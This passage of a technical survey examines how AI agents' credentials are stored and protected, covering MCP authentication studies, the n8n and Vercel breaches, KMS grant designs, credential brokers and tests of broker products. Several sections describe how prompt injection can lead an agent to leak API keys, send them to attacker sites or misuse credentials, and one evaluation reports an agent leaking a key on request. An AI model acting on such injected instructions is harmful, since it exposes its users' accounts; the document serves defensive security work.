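| AL2 | In dedicated secure hardware, such as a TPM (a security chip found in many PCs) or Apple's Secure Enclave, while the software around it is not isolated |
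| AL3 | In an enclave that also isolates the agent's code |

A service could then require AL2 and human approval for publishing a package, without knowing what kind of chip the developer's laptop contains. A laptop would typically reach AL2. If a service supports none of the newer mechanisms, the authenticator can get an ordinary token through a broker, but it counts the action as AL1 at most.

Nobody has yet built the whole system. The author, an independent researcher, reports no measurements of speed or usability and describes the security analysis as informal. The weakest part is probably how the authenticator decides whose requests to sign. It accepts requests only from processes descended from the one it launched, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which process is asking, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat the check. A simpler problem is that if the agent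 installs a malicious package, the package's install script could pass the check because it is also a descendant of the agent. The mandate would still limit what the script could do, and a person would still have to approve the riskiest actions, though the author accepts that people may start approving such requests without reading them.

The paper also argues that the design would have blocked the Nx theft, because there would have been no credentials on disk to steal. This assumes that developers remove their own stored tokens as well as the agent's.

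### How many MCP servers still use static keys

The figures given at the start, that 53% of 5,205 MCP servers used static keys and 8.5% used OAuth, come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study by Astrix, which sells products for managing such credentials. Astrix had a language model classify the servers from their README files, without running them or inspecting their code. The model put another 26.4% in an "unknown" category. These three groups make up the 88% of servers that needed credentials, so roughly six in seven of those the model could classify used static keys. The sample also leaned toward popular projects.

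A newer study, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found 7,973 live servers on the internet. About 30% used OAuth, 29% used static keys or tokens, and 41% exposed their tools without authentication. This OAuth share is not directly comparable with Astrix's lower one, because the newer study measured the authentication a server requires from the programs that connect to it, whereas Astrix mainly looked at the credentials a server needs for the services behind it. A server can require OAuth from its callers and still keep a static key for the database it queries.

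A server can use OAuth and still implement it badly. Zhou and colleagues were able to fully test 119 of the 2,428 OAuth servers, and every one had at least one flaw. The most common flaws, found in 96.6% of those tested, were in the feature that lets new client programs register themselves. Many of the flaws could let an attacker take over accounts. The researchers chose the 119 partly because they supported self-registration, so the other servers may differ.

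*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, July 2026) found that 91.8% of 414 internet-facing servers lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the larger study. Padilla counted only the servers he could test by interacting with them. Servers that require a login are harder to test, which may explain some of the gap.

Commercial products also still allow static keys. Three in four plugins for Microsoft's Security Copilot accept a long-lived API key, according to *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* by Okta, which sells login services that compete with such keys.

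### Storing the credential that issues the tokens

Even where a service does issue short-lived tokens, there is usually a longer-lived credential behind them:

| Method | Longer-lived credential | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE identity | Keys that sign the identity documents | The SPIRE server |
| OAuth token exchange | A client secret or private key that identifies the calling program | The agent's software, or a gateway |
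| GitHub App token | The App's private key | The server that requests tokens, or a key vault |
| Temporary AWS credentials | An AWS identity with permission to use the role | The gateway |
| On-demand database account | A database login that can create other users | The secrets manager |

An OAuth program may also hold a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again. A thief who copies the refresh token can do the same, unless the server has tied the token to a key. Operators can easily overlook credentials like these. Lynch and Panchal's example is meant to eliminate static secrets, but its agent still identifies itself to Entra with a stored client secret.

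Moving the longer-lived credential off the agent's machine protects it from prompt injection and malicious packages there, but makes the new location a better target. CodeRabbit, an AI code review service, has access to its customers' repositories. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) reports that security researchers got into the service's production servers, obtained its secrets, and gained read and write access to 1 million repositories, including private ones.

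In the worked inventory, the company needs a GitHub App's private key to issue the developer's hourly tokens. This key never expires. GitHub tells developers not to put it on users' devices, so the company has to run a small server to request the tokens. GitHub suggests keeping the key in a vault that signs with it but never releases it. Wilcox (2026) observes that many teams instead load the key straight into their programs, and it ends up in server memory, on laptops and in build systems.

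Hartman calls it an irreducible risk that the long-lived credential is in the broker's memory while the broker mints a token. That is true of a password or API key, which the broker has to present in full, but a key in a sign-only vault never has to enter the broker's memory because the broker needs only the signature. As with a KMS, an intruder on the company's token server could still request tokens for every repository the App can reach, but only until the company cut off their access.

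The database login has no equivalent, because the database requires the password itself. The secrets manager must store that password and decrypt it whenever it creates an account.

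## Choosing where the decryption key is kept and who can use it

A secrets manager, laptop or server that stores encrypted database passwords or agents' API keys needs a key to decrypt them. The operator can keep that key in a file near the encrypted secrets, or put it in a key management service (KMS) and let the server request decryptions. They can also require the server to get separate approval for each decryption. Using a KMS or requiring approval adds cost and delay, and each helps against some attackers much more than others.

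### A private key on the laptop

Small teams often want to keep their secrets in the same git repository as their code. SOPS is a tool that encrypts the values in a configuration file, and age is an encryption program that can protect SOPS's data keys. UT Austin's *Protecting secrets*, a set of course slides, explains how they work together:

1. SOPS generates a random data key and encrypts each value in the file with it. The names, such as `API_TOKEN`, stay readable.
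2. age encrypts the data key to the public key of each person who should be able to read the file.
3. SOPS adds an authentication code, so that it can detect later changes to the file.
4. The developer commits the encrypted file. The private age key stays on the laptop and never goes into git.

The age key pair serves as a master key. A stranger who copies the repository gets only ciphertext, and if someone alters one value, normal decryption fails. Someone could still replace the whole file, though, because anyone can encrypt a new data key to a public key.

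The slides recommend using the secrets through a wrapper script that decrypts one file in memory and passes its values to one command as environment variables. Each service has its own encrypted file, so a command that needs the Gemini key doesn't also receive the GitHub token. The wrapper also checks which folder the request comes from. UT Austin calls this a guardrail and not a boundary, because code that can read the age key can skip the wrapper and decrypt the files itself. A coding agent that runs as the developer can usually read that key, even if the key file is restricted to the developer's account.

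SOPS still prevents some leaks. If SOPS had encrypted the `.env.prod` file in the Copilot CLI test, the testers would have received only ciphertext, unless their instructions had also led the agent to run the decryption command.

Plaintext can still reach the disk during editing. When a developer opens an encrypted file to edit it, SOPS writes a temporary plaintext copy and deletes it after the editor closes. The editor's backup or crash-recovery features may keep another copy. A developer can avoid these copies by piping a new value directly into SOPS.

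SOPS can also use a master key in AWS KMS, with an encryption context such as `Environment:production`, according to SOPS's *Amazon AWS KMS*. The laptop then has no private key to copy, but any program that can use the developer's AWS login can decrypt the file through KMS.

### One key for every credential in n8n

n8n is a platform for building automated workflows, many of which now include AI agents. It stores the credentials for every service that its workflows use and encrypts them all with one key. GitGuardian explains that in a default installation, the database is a file on the server and the key is in a configuration file or an environment variable. Someone who obtains both can decrypt every credential on their own computer.

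Several flaws in 2026 gave attackers a way to get both. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Critical Flaws in n8n AI Workflow Automation Platform Allow Complete Takeover* (2026) reports on two that Pillar Security found. They let any logged-in user take complete control of the n8n server and steal every stored credential, including cloud keys and database passwords. n8n patched the first flaw, but the second, discovered 24 hours later, bypassed the patch. Version 2.4.0 fixed both in January.

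That version had other security flaws. The February government alert from CSA Singapore, *Critical Vulnerability in n8n Platform* (2026), warned of a flaw in versions before 2.5.2 that let an attacker run code on the server. Another flaw, which n8n fixed in 2.5.0, let anyone who could edit workflows read any file that the n8n process could read. GitGuardian reproduced an attack that used an API key for a privileged n8n account to obtain the encryption key and the encrypted credentials. Encryption didn't protect the credentials because the process that the attacker subverted could read the key.

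Some administrators had also chosen keys that an attacker could guess. GitGuardian found 31,793 n8n servers on the internet, of which 4,398 published an identifier that n8n had calculated from the encryption key. It compared these identifiers with weak keys that people had exposed on GitHub, and 129 of them, or about 3%, matched. The real number is probably higher, because GitGuardian couldn't check the other 27,395 servers this way and would have missed any weak key that wasn't on its list.

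An attacker who guesses the key still needs the database to decrypt the credentials. But n8n also used the key when creating login sessions, so the attacker could forge a session for some users, such as those who sign in through their company's login service. GitGuardian therefore recommends a separate random secret for sessions. It also recommends running workflow code in a separate container from the main n8n process, which keeps that code away from the key. Neither measure prevents someone with a valid login from using the stored credentials through a workflow.

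### Vercel's readable variables

Vercel hosts customers' websites and applications and stores the environment variables they need. In April 2026 an intruder decrypted some of these variables. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker first broke into Context.ai, an AI tool that a Vercel employee used, and took over the employee's Google Workspace account. The attacker used that account to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems, where they listed and decrypted the variables.

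The attacker reached only the variables that customers hadn't marked as "sensitive", which Vercel's systems could decrypt to plaintext for a person to read. Nothing in Vercel's account suggests that the attacker stole a master key. If they could use systems that already had permission to decrypt, they didn't need one, and keeping the master key in more secure hardware would not have stopped them.

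Marking a variable as sensitive stops people from reading it back, but some part of Vercel must still be able to decrypt it because the customer's application needs the value. The marking reduces the number of systems that can reveal the plaintext, which was enough in this case.

Vercel says the breach affected "a limited subset" of customers, plus "a small number" found later, but gives no totals. It calls the attacker highly sophisticated, a claim companies often make after a breach. It advised customers to treat every unmarked secret as potentially exposed and replace it. Customers had to know about the setting for marking secrets to benefit from it, and Vercel has since introduced what it calls stronger defaults.

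### Tying each stored credential to its owner

A gateway that holds credentials for many users' agents is an even more attractive target. In *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, Posta (2026) compares three arrangements by how much of the credential store an attacker can read after taking over the process that holds it. Posta works on agentgateway, the product he describes, and he is promoting one of the three designs.

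The product has two main parts, a gateway and a controller. The gateway adds the real credential to the agent's request before forwarding it. The controller stores the encrypted credentials, decrypts the one the gateway needs and sends it to the gateway. Posta assumes that the gateway can see the credential for the current request, and looks at how to protect the others.

All three arrangements use envelope encryption and add an encryption context, *c*, to the outer layer. When Alice connects her GitHub account, the controller stores her GitHub token, *s*, in a row containing Encrypt(*d*, *s*) and Encrypt(*m*, *d*; *c*), where *d* is a new data key and *m* is the master key. The context includes Alice's owner value, the address of GitHub's API and details that identify the row. The outer encryption produces an authentication tag that depends on *c*, so decrypting *d* with a different context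 fails even with the right master key.

The owner value is a keyed hash of the identifier that the company's login system uses for Alice. AWS's *Encryption context* warns that the context appears in plaintext in logs, so hashing keeps her actual identifier out of them. If the company changes login systems and Alice gets a new identifier, her stored credentials won't decrypt, and she will have to reconnect her accounts.

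This binding prevents the attack on shared databases that Arciszewski described. If an attacker copies Alice's encrypted token into Bob's row, the controller supplies Bob's owner value when it tries to decrypt the token, so decryption fails.

However, the controller has to reconstruct the context for every row it decrypts, so an attacker who compromises the controller can supply the correct context for any row. Whether the binding still protects Alice then depends on who else checks that the request is really hers.

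### Posta's first arrangement: a Kubernetes Secret

Posta's first arrangement keeps the master key in a Kubernetes Secret, an object that Kubernetes uses to supply passwords and keys to the programs it runs. The controller reads the key once at startup and then does all encryption and decryption in its own memory.

An attacker who takes over the controller can decrypt the whole store on another machine. So can anyone else who has a copy of the credential table and can read the Secret, such as a cluster administrator or someone with a backup of Kubernetes' own database. The operator has no record of these decryptions and can't withdraw a copied key. The attacker can also read credentials added later if they get a newer copy of the table.

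This is essentially the n8n arrangement with an extra layer of keys. Posta says nobody should use it in production, yet his sample configuration labels it the product's default.

### Posta's second arrangement: permission to decrypt any row

In the second arrangement, the master key is in AWS KMS, and the controller always has permission to decrypt every row. As with the billing key, the benefit is that an attacker has to keep calling a service that can log and refuse each request.

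According to Posta, a KMS stops a compromised controller from decrypting the store "silently, in bulk, and offline". The claim about bulk decryption is too strong, since he also says the attacker can call the KMS in a loop until they have read the whole table. AWS's request limits won't prevent this, because in July 2024 AWS doubled the default rate for this kind of operation to 100,000 requests a second in three of its regions (AWS, 2024).

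AWS policies can include conditions on the encryption context. In AWS's example, an application's role may decrypt only when the context lists `AppName` as `ExampleApp`. Letting the controller decrypt only the current user's rows would be an improvement, but a similar policy that lists permitted owners wouldn't achieve this. A policy that allowed only Alice's owner value would prevent the controller from serving Bob, and one that allowed both values would let a compromised controller read both users' rows at any time.

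The operator needs the policy to refer to the user making the request, but the KMS can't identify that user. It authenticates the controller, while Alice logs in to a different system and never contacts the KMS. The controller could include her name in its request, but if it were compromised, it could include any user's name. Posta points out that HashiCorp's Vault has the same limitation when the controller logs in on behalf of its users.

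Policies can also match tags on the caller, as AWS's *Least-privilege permissions* explains. In principle, a trusted service could issue the controller a separate temporary login for each user, tagged with that user's owner value. A single policy could require that tag to match the encryption context. Posta overlooks this possibility when he calls grants the only KMS mechanism for the job. The trusted service would still have to check who the user is before issuing each login, so the operator would need a separate component either way.

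### Posta's third arrangement: a grant for one row

A grant is a permission attached to a single KMS key. AWS explains that it specifies who receives the permission and which operations they may perform, and can require a particular encryption context. A program can create, use and delete a grant without changing any policies. AWS's own storage services often use grants this way.

In the third arrangement, the controller keeps the encrypted credentials but loses its standing permission to decrypt. It needs a new grant for each decryption, and only a separate component can create one. Posta calls this component a broker, but it never handles a credential, so "grant issuer" is a clearer name. The grant issuer has no database, ciphertext, data keys or permission to decrypt.

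When Alice's agent needs her GitHub token, the parts work together as follows:

1. The agent sends the gateway its request and a login token that identifies Alice.
2. The gateway signs a short proof that the request is live. The proof names GitHub, includes a hash of Alice's identifier, works once and expires after about 30 seconds.
3. The controller receives the login token and the proof. It finds Alice's row and asks the grant issuer for permission to decrypt it.
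4. The grant issuer checks the login token, the gateway's signature and whether anyone has used the proof before. It also checks the company's access rules.
5. It calculates Alice's owner value from the login token, and asks the KMS for a grant that lets the controller decrypt only with a context that includes this value, GitHub's address and the row's identifier.
6. The KMS creates the grant and returns a grant token, which the issuer passes to the controller.
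7. The controller sends the KMS the encrypted data key, the context and the grant token. The KMS checks them and returns the plaintext data key.
8. The controller decrypts the GitHub token and gives it to the gateway, which calls GitHub. The issuer then deletes the grant.

If a check fails at step 4, the issuer doesn't create a grant and the controller can't decrypt the row. A compromised controller can't obtain Bob's credential during Alice's request, because it can't forge the gateway's signature on a proof for Bob. It also can't use Alice's grant on Bob's row, because that row has a different owner value.

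For this arrangement to work, the operator has to remove the controller's standing permission to decrypt from every policy that contains it, because grants can only add permissions. The operator also has to limit which grants the issuer can create. AWS compares permission to create grants with permission to change the key's policy, since a program that can create grants can allow others to perform operations it can't perform itself, even someone in another AWS account. Posta's policy therefore allows the issuer to create grants only for the controller, only for decryption and only with a condition on the context.

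The policy can't require a fixed owner value, because the value changes with each request. An attacker who controls both the issuer and the controller can therefore create grants for every user and read the whole store. The operator gains little from the third arrangement if one administrator account or build system can change both programs.

An attacker who compromises only the controller can still copy the credentials it handles in plaintext. The controller decrypts a credential for each genuine request, and it also handles credentials when users first connect their accounts or when a token is renewed. A compromised gateway instead exposes the live credentials and lets the attacker sign proofs for any user whose login token the gateway receives.

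### An attack on 10,000 credentials

In this invented example, a controller stores 10,000 credentials. An attacker takes over the controller and decrypts 100 credentials a second. An alert reaches the operator after five minutes, during which users' agents make genuine requests that need 150 different credentials.

| Arrangement | Credentials readable when the alert is due | What the operator can still do |
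|---|---|---|
| Master key in a Kubernetes Secret | All 10,000, and there may be no alert because the KMS isn't involved | Nothing to stop the attacker from decrypting the copied table |
| KMS with standing permission | All 10,000, after 100 seconds | Cut off access, which protects only credentials added later |
| KMS with a grant for each request | The 150 in use | Cut off access, which protects the other 9,850 |

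Under the second arrangement, the attacker finishes 200 seconds before the alert. To save even half the store, the operator would have to notice the attack and withdraw the controller's permission within 50 seconds. An automatic response might be fast enough, but a person probably wouldn't be.

A rate limit would help more. If ordinary use never needs more than five decryptions a second, and something outside the controller enforces that limit, the attacker can read at most 1,500 credentials in five minutes. The limit will also delay real users whenever demand rises above it.

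The third arrangement still needs monitoring. If nobody notices the attacker for a whole working day in which agents use 4,000 of the credentials, the attacker gets all 4,000. The credentials of people who have stopped using the system stay safe, and in many companies those are a large part of the store.

Even the third arrangement doesn't stop a prompt injection from making Alice's agent misuse her GitHub account, because the login token and the gateway's proof are both genuine.

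### Where grants stop scaling, and OpenBao

AWS allows 50,000 grants per key by default and will raise the limit on request. That should be plenty if each grant lasts a second or two. But grants don't expire, as Barking Iguana's *KMS Grants for Per-Execution Decrypt* points out. If the issuer crashes before deleting a grant, the grant stays in place until a program or an administrator deletes it.

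If an issuer creates 20 grants a second and fails to delete one in a hundred, the leftover grants will reach the limit in just under three days. The KMS will then reject requests for more, and the controller won't be able to decrypt anything. An operator who uses grants therefore needs a separate job that regularly finds and deletes old ones.

Deleting a grant doesn't always take effect immediately either. According to AWS, a change to a grant usually takes effect within a few seconds but can take several minutes. The grant token lets the controller use a new grant without waiting, but nothing similar speeds up deletion. The delay does little harm in Posta's design because the controller has already seen the only credential the grant covers.

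Posta acknowledges that his design has a scaling problem. In a later post on the agentgateway blog, *Where KMS Grants Stop Scaling*, he proposes a variant that keeps the separate approval. Another follow-up rebuilds the third arrangement with OpenBao, an open-source secrets manager that began as a copy of Vault's code.

Outside AWS, OpenBao can do the job of a KMS. Its Transit feature keeps private keys inside OpenBao and performs operations with them on request, according to *Securing Agent Identity* by ControlPlane, which sells support for OpenBao. Separate approval is still necessary, because an attacker who takes over a controller with permission to decrypt everything in OpenBao can use that permission.

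One way around this is for the agent to log in to the secrets manager itself. HashiCorp's *Secure agent permissions with Vault* describes a feature of Vault's paid version in which the agent presents an OAuth token that also states the access it is requesting, so Vault can base its decision on both the agent and the request. However, the agent may receive the secret directly, which Posta's gateway is meant to prevent.

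An operator who runs their own key service also has to keep it available. GSI's *OpenBao*, a guide from a German research center, notes that OpenBao lacks the disaster-recovery replication that Vault's paid version offers. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55776* (2026) records a flaw that let a logged-in user with permission to create keys crash the OpenBao server with a single request. Every agent that relied on the server for decryption would have stopped working until the server restarted.

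### Deciding which arrangement is worth the cost

For a developer working alone, SOPS and age are an easy improvement on plaintext files, as long as the developer accepts that their own agent can probably decrypt the secrets. The company in the worked inventory has only two long-lived keys to put behind a broker, which will probably use both all day. Separate grants would protect very little, so a KMS with standing permission is enough. Posta likewise says that many operators can reasonably stop at the second arrangement. The third makes most sense for a store with thousands of users' credentials, of which only a few are in use at any moment.

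Operators may want to keep decrypted data keys in memory so that agents can continue working during an outage. But an attacker on the server could then immediately read every credential those keys protect. A controller that kept all its data keys for an hour would lose much of the benefit of the third arrangement, because an attacker could read an hour's worth of credentials at once.

The table compares the four options. "Server" means whatever program decrypts the secrets, such as n8n or Posta's controller.

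| | Private key on a laptop (SOPS and age) | Key on the server (n8n or a Kubernetes Secret) | KMS with standing permission | KMS with a grant for each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with only the repository or database | Reads nothing | Reads nothing, unless the key is weak or in the same backup | Reads nothing | Reads nothing |
| Attacker who controls the laptop or server | Reads every secret encrypted to that key | Reads the whole store, on any computer | Reads the whole store until the operator cuts off access | Reads credentials that pass through the server during the attack |
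| Prompt injection | May read the secrets, if the agent can run the decryption command | Can misuse credentials through the agent's tools | Same | Same |
| Cost | Free software, and a private key for each person to look after | No extra service | KMS fees, and permissions to maintain | KMS fees, and a grant issuer to run and secure |
| Added delay | Negligible | Negligible | One network call for each decryption | One call to the issuer and two to the KMS |
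| If the key service is down | Not affected, but losing the only private key means losing the secrets | Not affected, but losing the key means losing the secrets | The server can't decrypt anything new | Same, and also if the issuer fails or the key reaches its grant limit |

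## Using a broker so that the agent never holds the secret

The company in the worked inventory plans to move two long-lived keys, for the billing service and the model provider, behind a broker. The broker will add the right key to each request after it leaves the agent, so malicious code on the agent's machine will no longer find a key to steal.

### One call through a broker

Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* traces a call to GitHub through Agent Vault, an open-source broker that the company maintains. A call to the billing service would work the same way:

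1. The agent's environment contains a placeholder, such as `__billing_key__`, instead of the key. The agent builds an ordinary request and puts the placeholder where the key belongs.
2. A proxy setting on the agent's machine sends the request to the broker.
3. The broker identifies the agent and looks for a rule that matches the request's destination.
4. If there is one, the broker decrypts the billing key into its own memory.
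5. It replaces the placeholder with the key and forwards the request to the billing service.
6. The response returns to the agent through the broker.

The agent's existing tools need no changes, because they treat the placeholder like any other key. However, most web traffic is encrypted, so the broker has to decrypt a request before it can replace the placeholder. The agent's machine must therefore trust certificates that the broker issues in the names of other sites. This lets the broker read everything the agent sends through it. The broker's certificate-signing key also needs protection, because anyone who steals it could impersonate other sites to that machine.

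A broker can avoid this by having the agent call it directly. In the design that Kenney and colleagues tested, the agent names a connection and never handles a placeholder. With direct calls, the operator has to configure each tool to use the broker.

An administrator can enter the billing key into the broker by hand, but a token for a user's own account needs that user's consent. In Posta's design, if the gateway has no GitHub token for Alice, it rejects the agent's first call and returns a link. Alice opens the link in her browser and approves access, and GitHub sends the token to the gateway's store, so the agent never sees it. But the link reaches Alice through the agent's software, so she should check where it leads before approving access.

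### What has to hold

The broker must tie each key to one origin, such as `https://api.example.com`. If a prompt injection makes the agent send the placeholder to another site, the broker finds no matching rule and the site doesn't get the key.

The rule should also specify where in the request the key belongs. Infisical's broker replaces the placeholder wherever it appears, to support services that expect the key in unusual places. If that includes the request body, a call to the correct service could still expose the key. On a service where users post comments, for example, the key could end up in a comment that the agent can read. An operator can prevent this by allowing the replacement only in one named header or parameter.

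The agent's traffic must not be able to bypass the broker. The service will reject a bypassing request that carries only the placeholder, but the agent may have found another copy of the key, perhaps in git history. An attacker could also supply their own key and have the agent copy the company's data into the attacker's account at a permitted service.

A proxy setting can't guarantee that the agent's requests go through the broker, because programs can ignore the setting. Hartman recommends firewall or similar network rules that block direct connections to any service the broker handles. The agent's machine should also have no connection to the store where the broker keeps its secrets. He suggests comparing the service's logs with the broker's, since a call that appears only in the service's logs must have used a key from somewhere else.

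Infisical advises running the broker on a separate host from the agent. Containers on the same machine share an operating system kernel, and a flaw in it could expose the broker's memory to the agent. The broker should also be reachable only from the agents' private network, because anyone who can reach it and impersonate an agent can use the keys even without seeing them.

Finally, the broker must keep the key out of the responses it returns to the agent. Some services repeat a request's headers in error messages or debugging pages, so the broker should remove the key before passing these on. A redirect can expose the key to another site if the broker follows it and sends the same headers, so the broker should either refuse redirects or check the new destination as it would any other. Some services require the key in the web address, which programs often log. Kenney and colleagues recommend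 removing such keys from logs, along with authorization headers and cookies.

A broker may not recognize a new secret in a response. If the billing key has permission to create more keys, the agent can ask for one and receive it in plaintext. The operator should remove that permission at the billing service.

### Three models in an Internet-Draft

The proxy described above is one of three models in Hartman's *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, published in March 2026. CB4A is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's document tracker lists it as an individual submission with no IETF group behind it, so it is best read as one person's detailed proposal. The first version was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and no second version seems to have followed, so the draft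 has probably lapsed.

| | Model A: proxy | Model B: minted token | Model C: handed-over key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | The service's response | A short-lived token with narrow permissions | The real long-lived key |
| Who calls the service | The broker | The agent | The agent |
| Which services it works with | Any, if the broker can handle their requests | Those that issue short-lived tokens | Any, if someone can revoke the key afterward |
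| What a thief gets from the agent | No credential for the service | A token that works until it expires | A key that works until the broker revokes it |
| Hartman's advice | Use as a fallback | Use wherever possible | Use only for old services with no alternative |

In Model C, the broker schedules the key's revocation as soon as it hands the key over. Hartman warns that if revocation fails, the key stays valid indefinitely. The model is also less convenient than it looks, because each revoked key needs a replacement. If a service can't create keys automatically, a person has to make a new one for every task.

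All three models separate the component that approves requests from the component that holds secrets. The approving component checks the agent's identity, the service and the requested action against the operator's rules. If it approves the request, it signs a decision and sends it to the component that holds secrets, which fetches the secret and issues a token or makes the call. The agent also submits a written reason for each request, but the approving component must ignore it because a compromised agent could write a convincing one. Hartman therefore keeps the reason only for later investigations.

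According to Hartman, compromising one component "does not yield the other". An attacker who controls only the approving component gets no secrets directly, though they could approve requests from an agent they also control. The separation protects less if the attacker controls the component that holds the secrets. That component checks the signed approvals itself, so the attacker can skip the check and fetch any secret the component is allowed to read from the secret store. In Posta's third arrangement for stored credentials, by contrast, the KMS does not decrypt without a separate grant, even if the attacker controls the program that requests decryption.

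### Whether agents should hold minted tokens

Hartman recommends minted tokens mainly for speed and scale. The agent calls the service directly, so the broker isn't a bottleneck and doesn't have to understand every service's request format. Large cloud providers already issue such tokens in enormous numbers. He would use DPoP to tie each token to a private key, so that a stolen token is useless without that key.

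Posta, whose own product uses the proxy model, calls this recommendation "backward" for most companies today and argues that the proxy should be the main model. A minted token is still a reusable secret in the memory of a program that an attacker can manipulate. He concedes that DPoP would solve much of the problem, but it doesn't protect GitHub's personal access tokens, ordinary API keys or most OAuth tokens for commercial web services. He adds that many services can't exchange a company login for a token that acts as a particular user.

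Hartman also falls back on a proxy when a service can't issue short-lived tokens, so the two disagree only about services that can, such as AWS and Google Cloud.

For those services, speed seems a weak reason to avoid a broker that runs nearby. In a test described below, a local broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request, while an agent may wait a second or more for its model to choose the next step. A distant broker would add more delay, and Infisical notes that the delays add up when an agent makes hundreds of calls in a row.

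Reliability isn't a clear advantage for minted tokens either. Hartman's comparison counts the proxy as a single point of failure but not the minting broker. But his sample request is for a token that lasts 60 seconds, and the broker issues nothing if one of its main components is down, so an outage would stop most agents within about a minute. There is a stronger case for minted tokens when an agent reads terabytes from cloud storage, because a narrow token lets it read the data directly instead of pulling it all through a proxy.

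In Posta's design, the agent's software holds a login token that identifies Alice to the gateway, so he overstates his case when he writes that the agent's side of the connection has nothing worth stealing. Someone who steals the token and can reach the gateway may be able to use every credential the gateway stores for her. But they have to send every request through the gateway, where the operator can inspect it and cut off access at once. A minted token may keep working until it expires, because some services cache their decisions and don't apply a revocation immediately.

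For an agent that reads text from strangers and makes a modest number of calls, the proxy is probably the better choice. An individual draft by Sweeney from July 2026 also gives agents permissions for specific operations instead of the underlying OAuth tokens. The company in the worked example can use the proxy for both of its keys without having to weigh it against short-lived tokens, because neither service issues them.

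### Sixteen probes of one broker

Kenney and colleagues tested whether their own company's broker product, Corvic Security Vault, keeps secrets away from agents' code. They ran two experiments on 27 September 2026 in the sandbox where the product executes that code, and specified the expected result of each probe in advance.

The first experiment used a connector for FRED, an economic data service. The researchers searched the sandbox's environment variables, 12 common credential locations and any mounted secrets. They tried to reach the metadata services of two cloud providers. They also called FRED, two unrelated APIs, and three "echo" services, which send back whatever they receive, so the researchers could see whether the broker had attached a key.

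In the second, they used a GitHub connector. They asked GitHub which account the request belonged to, inspected the request's headers before it left the sandbox, and again called echo services and an unrelated API.

As controls, these experiments required a call to the right service to succeed and calls to the wrong services to arrive without the key. A sandbox with no network connection would pass the second check but fail the first.

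All 16 scored probes gave the expected result. Five tested whether the broker added the key only for the right host. There were two probes each for environment variables, files, cloud metadata, disclosure to other sites, and whether the code could observe the key. The last checked that an authorized call worked. GitHub recognized the account although the calling code contained no key. With the GitHub connector attached, a call to OpenAI's API failed for lack of authentication, as it should have.

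The call to FRED failed because Corvic's broker was set up to send the key in an authorization header, but FRED takes it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues present this as a functional failure with a secure outcome, since no key leaked, and it doesn't count against the 16. But it weakens the first experiment. The researchers never showed that this connector could deliver a key anywhere, so the key's absence from the echo services proves little. The evidence that the broker withholds a key from the wrong sites comes mainly from the second experiment, which used two echo services and one API.

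The researchers didn't test redirects, OAuth token renewal, browser tools or a permitted service that an attacker has taken over, and they didn't run any standard prompt injection tests. They also didn't verify how the product encrypts stored secrets, where it keeps the decryption keys or which administrators can use them, so their work doesn't show how well the secrets would be protected from an attacker who broke into the broker.

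Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats with and without the broker. They rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, so the highest possible score is 25.

| Threat | Without the broker | With the broker |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection through content the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
| The secret goes to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
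| Code finds the secret in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| The connector has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| The secret leaks through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Someone misconfigures the connector | 9 | 6 |

The authors assigned these scores by judgment and did not measure them. The overall pattern is plausible, because a broker hides the key but doesn't narrow its permissions. The lower score for misconfiguration is harder to accept, because one of the two connectors they tried was misconfigured. The list also omits an attacker taking over the broker, the main new risk a broker creates.

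### Requests that the broker builds itself

Besides hiding the key, a broker can limit what the agent asks for. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype in which the agent first asks for a "capability", meaning permission to make one kind of request. The broker checks its rules and returns a handle that works only in the agent's current session, for a limited time and a limited number of calls.

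For a web API, a capability might permit only POST requests to one path on one host, with a body that follows a set format. The broker rejects any authorization header that the agent supplies, which stops an attacker from substituting their own key. The broker then adds the real key, sends the request and removes any credentials from the response.

CapSeal handles SSH, the usual way to run commands on a remote server, more strictly. Many tools let a program use a user's SSH key through a local connection without seeing the key, but a compromised agent could use that connection to log in anywhere the key works. In CapSeal, the broker runs the command itself. It restricts the server, the user account, the beginning of the command, the number of arguments and the amount of output. It also checks the server's key, so it can reject an impostor that uses the right server name.

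In CapSeal's evaluation, when a prompt asked the agent to reveal a web API key, the agent leaked it every time in both comparison systems, which gave it the key directly, and never in CapSeal. CapSeal's result was almost certain by design, because its agent doesn't have the key.

In the other security tests, none of the three systems leaked an SSH key or made an unauthorized request. Judging from the confidence intervals, each combination had about 100 trials. Since the systems without CapSeal's restrictions did equally well, these tests provide no evidence that the restrictions work.

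A web request took a median of 0.309 milliseconds through the CapSeal broker and 0.160 without it, and an SSH command took 7.678 milliseconds instead of 7.470. Jin and colleagues ran these tests against local servers, and the SSH figures exclude login time. They also assume that the attacker has no administrator access to the broker's machine, because an attacker with that access could read the keys from memory.

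### A broker beside each healthcare agent

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a security design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit there found 12 API keys in one agent's shell profile. Two other configuration files containing credentials were readable by every account on their machines.

Maiti's remedy is a sidecar, a small helper container that runs next to each agent's container. The agent sends its request to a local address, and the sidecar adds the key and forwards the request. The sidecar can also limit the number, size and destinations of requests. Nothing has to intercept encrypted traffic, because the agent calls the sidecar directly.

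The design appears not to be fully deployed, although the abstract says it is. The paper later calls the system with sidecars the "current migration target", and the most recent virtual machines it describes still keep their credentials in `.env` files. Maiti reports no tests of the sidecar. The paper is good evidence of how agents' keys end up scattered across machines, but it does not show that a sidecar fixes the problem in a working hospital system.

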